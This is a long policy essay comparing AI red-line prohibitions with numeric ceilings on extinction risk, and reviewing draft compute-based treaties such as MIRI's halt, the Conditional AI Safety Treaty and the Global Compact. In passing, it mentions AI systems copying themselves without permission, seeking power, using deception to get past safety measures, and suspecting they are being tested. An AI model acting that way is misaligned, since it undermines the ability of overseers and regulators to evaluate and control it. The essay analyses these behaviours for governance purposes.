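A prohibition such as "AI must not copy itself without permission" is much easier to understand than a maximum yearly probability, but turning it into a test is harder. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer written for the launch, suggests that experts first describe behavior that is definitely acceptable and behavior that is definitely not, then use individual cases to narrow the gray area between them.

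Self-replication suits this method fairly well because it consists of identifiable actions. Power-seeking does not, because it is harder to define. The explainer tentatively defines it as an action that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which might include an agent installing a useful program on the computer it is working on. A ceiling of one in a million per year is precise, but nobody can yet reliably calculate whether a model meets it.

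Prohibitions are probably easier to negotiate. The campaign calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and counts this as an advantage. States that accept very different amounts of risk can ban the same thing without saying how much they accept. The campaign also points to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. States that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 metric tons.

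These precedents are less encouraging than they look. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons program after joining it. Autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's own examples, show how slowly states can agree on a prohibition. States still disagree about which of these weapons to ban and which only to restrict, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Government experts have a three-year mandate to work out the elements of an agreement by consensus, but the mandate leaves open whether the agreement would be binding.

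The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, came up independently at every workshop it held. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favor them, so this is weak evidence of what the most reluctant states would sign.

A breach of a prohibition on a use or behavior is easier to prove than a breach of a risk ceiling. One authenticated log of a model copying itself is enough to prove a breach. No single event could prove that a developer had exceeded a ceiling of one in 10,000, because an unlikely event can happen even when the risk is below the ceiling. Capability bans have less of this advantage, since regulators would depend on many of the same tests they would use to estimate risk, though a ceiling would also require estimates of attackers and defenses.

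Even a prohibition involves uncertainty once someone has to prove compliance. The launch explainer concludes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. A low average error rate would not be enough, because attackers search for the inputs that make a model fail. The explainer compares this with nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure before they start a reactor. The comparison is sensible, but it requires someone to decide how low that probability must be, which a red line was supposed to make unnecessary.

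The two forms differ most in how they treat trade-offs. Knowledge that helps a terrorist modify a virus may also help a laboratory design a vaccine. Under a ceiling, regulators could allow a model with that knowledge if its safeguards kept the risk low enough, but a capability ban would forbid it. Bans can also come too early. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and a treaty that prohibited anything more capable would have ruled out every chatbot in use today. However, a company that profits from a model can nearly always describe large benefits, and a ban that allows no trade-offs prevents it from using them to justify an exception.

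### Why an enforced prohibition still tolerates some risk

Suppose that developers plan to release 100 models, each with a 2% chance of having a forbidden capability. Regulators test all of them, but the tests miss 10% of the models that have it. The chance that any one model has the capability and passes anyway is:

0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

The chance that at least one of the 100 slips through is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 = 0.18, or about 18%

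The treaty would allow no exceptions, yet there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of a forbidden model reaching the public. Bringing that chance below 1% would require tests that miss only about one forbidden model in 200.

A forbidden model on the market is not yet a catastrophe. If each one that slips through has a 1% chance of leading to a mass-casualty attack, the expected number of attacks from all 100 models is:

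100 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.002

This corresponds to a risk of about 0.2%. States that adopted the prohibition and this testing standard would have accepted that risk without discussing it. They would also have made a trade-off, because stricter tests catch more dangerous models but usually fail more harmless ones too. If the tests wrongly fail 5% of the roughly 98 harmless models, about five useful products never reach users.

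Supporters of red lines can accept this arithmetic. Every country prohibits murder, and none employs enough police to prevent every one, but nobody concludes that the law permits the murders that remain. A prohibition changes what people must do and whom others can blame. A developer that stays within a risk ceiling has followed the rules even if the unlikely disaster happens, whereas a developer subject to a prohibition has broken them as soon as its model crosses the line. It must withdraw the model when anyone discovers the problem, and it can't defend itself by saying that the estimated risk was small. An employee who finds a breach can report a violation instead of having to dispute a probability.

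How much of this holds depends on the treaty's wording. If passing the official tests is a complete defense, a developer whose dangerous model passes them has not violated the treaty, and the prohibition becomes a testing standard. Blame also does little to prevent the worst outcomes. The launch explainer accepts that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behavior that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, so it demands proof before deployment.

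### The best case for each form

Prohibitions work best where the forbidden thing is itself the harm. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), which argues from human rights law, distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce from those inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is sufficient. A government that scores its citizens for obedience is already harming them, so there is no need to estimate the probability of harm. A ban also makes sense where obeying it requires giving up very little. For example, requiring a human to decide whether to launch a nuclear missile does not deprive anyone of a medicine or a useful product.

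The argument for risk ceilings is stronger than the argument for red lines when an ability is both dangerous and useful, or when dangers add up. A hundred models could each comply with every red line and still together create an intolerable risk, which only a limit on the total would address. Jackson and colleagues add that numerical risk models let regulators compare different dangers and measure how much a safeguard reduces risk. A ceiling on the risk of mass deaths also covers, in principle, routes to disaster that no negotiator thought to prohibit, although an analyst who had not thought of them would leave them out of the estimate as well.

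Prohibitions and probabilities can work together. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to require firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events and to use probabilities for the remaining risks. The scientists of the International Dialogues moved in a similar direction at their next meeting, in Venice in 2024, whose statement appears in Gardels' *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They kept their red lines and added early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Developers of more advanced systems would have to submit a detailed safety argument showing "a low probability of harm", though the scientists did not say how low. States could require independent experts to approve the argument before training or deployment continued.

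## Numeric ceilings on the probability of human extinction

Several scientists have named the highest probability of human extinction that they think people should accept. Their ceilings range from 2% in total down to one in a quadrillion per year. No government has adopted any of them. Some researchers and executives at AI companies put the actual risk at 10% or more, above all of these ceilings. The ceilings differ widely because people choose different precedents and disagree about how much the benefits of AI and the lives of future generations should count.

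### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, took one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction would be much worse, he put its acceptable chance at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. By that standard, he said, today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous".

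Russell has also used a different starting figure. According to Koch, a columnist for The New World, Russell accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown and, again, about a one-in-100-million chance of extinction, roughly the risk from an asteroid. Because the ceiling stayed the same when the starting figure changed by a factor of ten, it looks more like a judgment than the result of a calculation.

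Both starting points are stricter than the American limit on core damage, one in 10,000 per reactor-year. If Russell had started from that figure and required extinction to be 10 to 100 times less likely, his ceiling would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million, a thousand times looser than his actual ceiling.

The step from a meltdown to extinction is lenient, however. Suppose that a meltdown kills 8,000 people. Extinction would kill a million times as many, so a regulator who wanted the same number of expected deaths from both would need a ceiling of:

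0.0000001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0000000000001, or one in ten trillion per year

Russell's ceiling allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year worldwide. He also wants limits on harms other than extinction. In February 2026 he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reported.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that superintelligence would escape human control before they build it. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at practically everything. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, named this probability the Compton constant. It differs from the probability of extinction, since people might lose control and survive, or die out in an engineered epidemic that no AI started.

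The name refers to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton about this for The American Weekly in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was "slightly less".

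Later writers changed the number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, puts the odds at slightly less than one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure. A Guardian report on Tegmark's proposal, preserved on News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives the same odds. Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000, ten times larger than Buck's, and call the story apocryphal.

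There may never have been a calculation behind any of these numbers. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the project's technical report and found no probability estimate or any result that could yield one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical work, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition was impossible. Kent still thinks that Compton gave Buck the number, because Compton never corrected her article. If so, three in a million was roughly the risk to all life that Compton thought worth taking in a war against the Nazis, even though the actual risk was nil.

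Compton's three in a million was a ceiling, but Tegmark's constant is only an estimate of the probability of losing control. A company that calculated a 90% chance, Tegmark's own figure, would meet his request by publishing it. He hopes the result would have political consequences. PC Gamer reports that he wants several companies to agree on one method because he thinks this would create the pressure needed to make them act on safety.

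### How far the estimates exceed the ceilings

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned in protest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how the exchange made such estimates a question for lawmakers and investors. According to Semafor, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". The interview with Russell quotes earlier figures of 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, but these are for catastrophe in general and have no time period.

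Hubinger's figure has a period, so it can be compared with a yearly ceiling. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would correspond to:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105, or about 1% per year

This is about a million times Russell's looser ceiling and ten million times his stricter one. Russell's own multiples are ten times smaller, which implies a yearly risk of about one in 1,000.

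Two more ceilings show how wide the range is. Some people feared that particle colliders might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. Kent argued that the yearly risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (10^-15) to be consistent with official policy on radiation. With today's population, that is one expected death every 125,000 years. At the other extreme, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue if the total probability of extinction were below 2%. According to the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Aaronson's reason is that other things also threaten to wipe people out and AI might prevent them. Aaronson calls a person's limit their "Faust parameter".

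| Ceiling | Highest risk allowed over ten years | Times exceeded by a 10% risk | Gap in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% (total, no period) | 5 | 0.7 |
| Compton, as Buck reported it | 3 in a million (one test) | 33,000 | 4.5 |
| Russell, looser figure | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 6 |
| Russell, stricter figure | 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 7 |
| Kent | 1 in 100 trillion | 10 trillion | 13 |

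The estimates are weak evidence. Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people hear Hubinger's 10% as an expert finding, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This complaint about the 10% is fair, but even if Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times Russell's looser ceiling. To conclude that the risk is below that ceiling, one has to believe it is practically zero, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun does.

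Hubinger's estimate also concerns where AI development is heading. He considers the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. His estimate is therefore relevant to whether companies should continue toward superintelligence, but it is of little help in deciding whether they should withdraw a model now on sale.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

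Russell and Kent derive their ceilings from the risks that people accept from power stations and radiation, which have modest benefits compared with what AI companies promise. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting if AI made everyone much richer.

In his first model, AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from one more year of AI, as a share of yearly consumption, is:

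0.01 × 6 = 0.06, or 6%

The gain is 10%, so people should go ahead. But as they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call well-being "utility". With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. They should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would consume 55 times as much as today and would have run a total risk of:

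1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 0.33, or one in three

Many economists think well-being has an upper limit. Jones's parameter γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, with γ = 1 for logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining gap to the limit. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people should then stop using AI after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2, because the expected loss is 12% from the first year. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up". Under logarithmic utility, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to not using AI at all.

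His second model replaces the yearly choice with a single decision to adopt AI or not, and gives the highest one-time risk of extinction at which adopting it is still worthwhile:

| What AI brings if people survive | γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
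| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| **With more weight on the future** | | | |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 91.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 99.2% | 91.2% | 91.0% |

It may seem odd that unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% at γ = 2. On Jones's figures, an average American already has six-sevenths of the highest possible well-being, so even infinite consumption adds only the last seventh. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also deliver much of that seventh eventually, which halves the advantage of getting it now:

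1/7 × 1/2 = 0.071

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than wealth does. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both make people less likely to die, so they trade off directly, and the gain from longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer. At γ = 2 or 3, Hubinger's 10% is too high if AI only makes people rich, even infinitely rich, but acceptable if AI also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

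### What future generations do to the answer

Putting more weight on future generations can raise or lower the tolerable risk. In Jones's baseline, each later year counts 2% less than the one before. When he lowered this discount to 0.55%, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the discount approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because extinction would destroy an endless future while the gain from extra wealth is limited.

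If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk to about 91%. Fewer deaths make the future population larger, which almost cancels the discount and reduces it to 0.05% a year. The future with AI is then worth about 11 times as much as the future without it, so a one-in-11 chance of reaching it is enough:

1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91

Jones checked whether this depends on population growth by imagining a world with a fixed number of births, in which AI doubles everyone's lifespan. The acceptable risk was still 50%.

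Few people would accept a 50% chance of human extinction in exchange for longer lives, and Jones mentions a likely reason. His model treats the death of 10% of the population as no better or worse than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all of his figures. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting. If safety research could reduce the risk in a few years, delaying might be best even when the risk is below the cutoff.

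Counting each future person leads to much stricter ceilings. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, but if future people are counted, the expected loss is ten billion lives. Häggström is reluctant to base policy on such calculations, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can justify almost anything. He finds it simpler to point out that everyone now alive could die.

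Jones's model also suggests why states would struggle to agree on one ceiling. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they have reason to accept more risk. With γ = 2 in his formula, people who consume half as much as Americans could accept a risk of about 14% in exchange for unlimited consumption, twice the American figure. Their government might still want a stricter limit than this if it expects most of the wealth from AI to go to other countries.

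### Whether a ceiling legitimizes the risk

Any ceiling above zero allows someone to endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developers, the driver asks his passengers, who would refuse. Russell compares the AI race to playing Russian roulette with all of humanity (Fortune, 2026).

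Part of the objection is that a treaty with a numeric ceiling would permit AI companies, on behalf of billions of people, to run a certain risk of extinction, which no public authority has yet done. How much this matters depends on the number. A ceiling of 2% would permit 160 million expected deaths, while a ceiling of one in 100 million would permit 80, fewer than many accepted technologies cause in a year.

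The meaning of consent is less clear here than in medicine, where patients can refuse a treatment. If every person could veto a project that affects the whole world, none would go ahead, but without a veto, some people will bear a risk they didn't agree to. Häggström therefore looks to collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He sees no country where this has happened. Even if it happened in the United States, the vote would not bind or represent anyone in Nigeria or Brazil. An international agreement would at least involve their governments, giving their citizens more say than they have now.

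Critics can also object that a number, once chosen, is hard to change, a problem psychologists call anchoring. Compton's figure of three in a million, for example, probably did not come from a calculation, yet people were still repeating it, in three incompatible versions, 66 years after Buck's article. Estimates of 10% or 20% may similarly anchor negotiators. A ceiling of 1% per decade would look like a tough compromise beside those estimates, though it would be 100,000 times Russell's looser figure.

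The remaining worry is that developers would treat the ceiling as an allowance to use up. A company whose risk was a hundredth of the limit could drop an expensive safeguard and still comply. The allowance can also multiply. If regulators applied Aaronson's 2% to each new model separately, which he did not propose, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases:

1 − 0.98^35 = 0.51, or 51%

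Regulators can keep the risk from multiplying by capping the total. They could also require companies to keep reducing the risk below the ceiling, as radiation rules do. Without that requirement, an AI company in a race may gain customers by taking all the risk the ceiling allows.

### Replies to the objection

The simplest argument against a ceiling of zero is that it is unattainable. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. A literal ban on all extinction risk would forbid everything, so people must tolerate some risk. But this does not support a ceiling as high as 2%, because the unavoidable extinction risks of daily life are many orders of magnitude smaller.

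A better reply is that having no ceiling permits more risk than having one. Kent's collider case shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on a number beforehand. Around 1999, physicists reviewing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York used the survival of the Moon to calculate upper bounds on the risk of destroying the earth. Under one set of assumptions the bound was about one in 10,000, which they called "a comfortable margin of error" in their first draft. With six billion people alive at the time, that bound allowed for 600,000 expected deaths. The physicists withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it, and they had separate theoretical reasons to think a disaster was impossible. But Kent believed the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original draft. He recommended that society agree on acceptable bounds well in advance, with advice from experts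 who have no stake in the experiment.

AI companies are now in the position of those physicists, but with much less theory to reassure them. The objection about permission depends on companies holding back without it, and so far they have carried on.

A ceiling can also shift the burden of proof to developers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report said that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and called for further research. Häggström compares this to the atomic bomb project's report, which also ended by recommending more work. An assurance of "probably not" would not satisfy a ceiling of one in 100 million. Russell wants developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk of losing control is below the limit, and none can do so today. His ceiling would therefore prohibit deployment until someone finds a way to prove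 safety.

This reply depends on a strict ceiling and a skeptical regulator. With a ceiling of 2% or 5%, a company could probably assemble a plausible case, and approval would give it the legitimacy that critics fear. Compliance with a very low ceiling is hard to demonstrate because, as *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains, the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake can be far larger than the risk it claims to establish. If one such argument in 1,000 is badly wrong, no single argument can show that a risk is below one in 100 million.

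### A prohibition with conditions and no number

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and does not specify an acceptable probability of extinction. It says governments should not lift the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute organized the statement, and the more than 800 initial signatories included Russell and several Nobel laureates (The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025). Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, although both had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

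The two conditions address much of the legitimization objection. They do not approve any risk of extinction in advance or set a number for negotiators to anchor on or companies to use up, and they require developers to convince both scientists and the public before proceeding. The public support condition also comes close to the collective consent that Häggström asks for, though the signatories did not specify how to measure public support or whether each country's public must agree.

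Scientists judging whether superintelligence is safe would still have to decide how much risk to accept. One might call it safe at a 1% chance of extinction and another only at one in a billion, and a survey could record both as part of the same consensus. A government that wanted to lift the ban would have an interest in leaving "safe" undefined. Russell's support for both the Statement and a numeric ceiling is consistent, since his number could define "safely".

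The prohibition also covers only superintelligence, so someone could use a less capable model to engineer a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity without breaching it. A ceiling on total risk would, in principle, include that danger. The prohibition would also need to be international. Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball discussed the risks of one country imposing a ban alone in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. To enforce an international ban, inspectors would need something they can measure long before scientists agree on what is safe.

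## Draft treaties and compacts that use computing power as the limit

Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence need a limit they can check before anyone builds the dangerous system. Most people who draft such agreements have based the limit on training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Three texts from 2025 and 2026 set different rules above the limit. The proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would ban the training. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require audits, and the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks would require tests before release. No government has adopted any of them.

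### Why drafters count operations

MIRI's draft is the most detailed of the three. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit what a model can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas anyone who knows the number and speed of a developer's chips and how long they will run can calculate the number of operations in advance.

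Take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the low numerical precision that is quickest for training, and with the chips half busy, each performs about 990 trillion operations per second:

16 × 990 trillion = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate the 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) and two years to reach 10^24. Reaching 10^26 in 12 days would take about 100,000 chips, and a data center of that size is very hard to hide. The supply of chips is also easy to watch because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns.

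Compute is also a rough guide to danger, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but drafters disagree about where the danger begins. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. In one of those proposals, Cass-Beggs and colleagues based the limits on risk instead. They suggested that only an international laboratory should develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and that nobody should develop it above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist. They described both levels in words, without numbers.

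### MIRI's draft: a halt

Under MIRI's draft, states would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and anyone could train a model freely below 10^22. The technical body that runs the agreement could exempt specific applications, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The ban would set its limit below the computing power already used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers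 to scrap dozens of large warships.

The United States and China would control the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Every training run in the monitored range would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement.

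To make cheating difficult, states would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into registered facilities. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. States would offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country.

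The council must approve each of these short-notice inspections unanimously, which is a weakness because the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its intelligence services to discover a secret project in the other country, as the two would probably do anyway. If a state broke the ban, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data center.

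Scher and colleagues insist on a halt because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. They don't expect licensing to solve this, since regulators wouldn't know either. They cite estimates of around a 10% chance of extinction and call that unacceptable. By comparison, they note, the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

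They also reject waiting until models look more dangerous. Developers might pass the dangerous point without noticing, and once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to control its use as well as any further training. The halt would have to be global. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

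This reasoning depends on how hard the safety problem is. Someone who expects researchers to solve it gradually, by studying each new generation of models, would see less need for a halt that could last decades. Some AI companies hope to use AI to do the safety research, which would shorten any pause. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to do the work might not be trustworthy. Companies have since come to rely much more on research done by AI, but this has not yet produced a method that guarantees a model does what its developers intend.

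The draft does not state how small the risk of extinction must be before training can resume. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a research field with a record of solving safety problems over several years, and a consensus that its methods work. They call the compute limits guesses and set them low because they think setting them too high would do enormous harm.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a pause if risk is "unacceptable"

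Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, propose a treaty that would let development continue until auditors find a reason to stop it. Auditors would examine each model above a compute threshold, as well as its developer's information security and how the developer makes decisions. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development "if risks are unacceptable".

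The compute threshold determines only which models the auditors examine. The tolerable level of risk depends on the meaning of "unacceptable", which the proposal's abstract does not define. If the treaty didn't define it either, the institutes would have to, and their voting rule could matter more than their tests. Suppose five institutes would vote to pause a model if its yearly risk of catastrophe exceeded one in 10, one in 100, one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in a million, respectively.

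| Votes needed for a pause | Highest risk that can continue |
|---|---|
| One institute | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three of five | 1 in 1,000 |
| All five | 1 in 10 |

The same institutes, with the same evidence, could allow 100,000 times as much risk if a pause required a unanimous vote than if any one of them could order it. Negotiators who let the experts decide what "unacceptable" means would therefore still be choosing a level of risk when they wrote the voting rule.

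The burden of proof matters just as much, because tests rarely settle whether a model is safe. When the evidence is unclear, development continues if the institutes must prove danger and stops if the developer must prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that evaluations cannot "act as a 'certification' function". They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer difficult biology questions is probably no help to a bioterrorist, but one that can may not be much help either. He suggests trials that would convince a skeptic, such as testing whether non-experts with the model can do the laboratory work. The campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

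Elected ministers would have a better claim to define "unacceptable" than the staff of testing institutes, who could then judge whether a model exceeds the limit. But ministers promised in Seoul to look for thresholds and have not yet defined the term. A pause ordered by a network without China would also have little effect on Chinese developers, and Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China.

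The treaty's main advantage over a halt is that it requires governments to give up much less at the start, when few of them believe a halt is necessary. But they would have to trust auditors to recognize the danger in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can, and the finding that leading models often suspect they are being tested supports their doubt.

### The Global Compact: tests before release

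On July 6, 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched a proposal in Geneva for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, lists the four risks it covers:

- cyberattacks, including the danger that AI in nuclear warning systems leads to a fatal mistake
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- mass persuasion and manipulation
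- irreversible loss of human control over AI

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) says the compact would apply special scrutiny to models that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. The lower figure is close to reference points in South Korean and Chinese rules, and a draft bill in the US Congress uses a comparable one. Governments might therefore accept it quite easily, though its familiarity is not evidence that the danger starts at that level.

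Developers would test these models for the four risks before releasing them. They would also have about 72 hours to report serious incidents, including stolen model weights, failed biological safeguards and models that use deception to get past safety measures. Countries would share definitions and standards, but each would apply them through its own regulators. At the launch, Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), called this a "rather light form of regulation".

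Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) adds that countries that import AI could put pressure on developers whose own governments do little, by requiring certificates, insurance or risk assessments before a system enters their markets. Brazil and South Africa, for example, could use their large markets to influence foreign companies they cannot regulate directly, but this would not cover models that those companies use only internally.

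The compact does not set a tolerable level of risk, and with no central regulator, each country could set its own. The compute threshold is also unclear because it is given as a range that spans a factor of ten. A developer that used 3 × 10^26 operations could argue that its model falls below the threshold, and a regulator could argue that it doesn't.

### Why compute tracks risk poorly

The number of operations used to train a model never measured access to the model or its safeguards, and it is becoming a worse guide to how capable the model is. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world at the time.

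Those models would fall below the compact's range, but some would probably still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kaplan's figure does not cover every model. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26, and that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require.

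After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers can also make it more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A treaty that counted only the compute used in the first stage would miss these gains. MIRI's draft counts the compute used in both stages but not the compute used to run a finished model, even though giving a model more time to work on a problem can also improve its results.

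Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and low-precision operations are faster and less demanding. A limit on computing power therefore needs a rule for converting between precision levels, or two developers could report different totals for the same amount of work. Scher and colleagues would count either the raw total or its equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

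### How long a fixed cap holds

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then, but models trained with 10^26 operations become more capable every year as developers improve their algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year, so a model that takes 6 × 10^26 operations to train this year could be matched next year with about 10^26.

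A cap holds until efficiency gains have used up the margin between the cap and the compute that a dangerous model needs. If the margin is a factor of M, the time this takes is:

years = log M ÷ log 6

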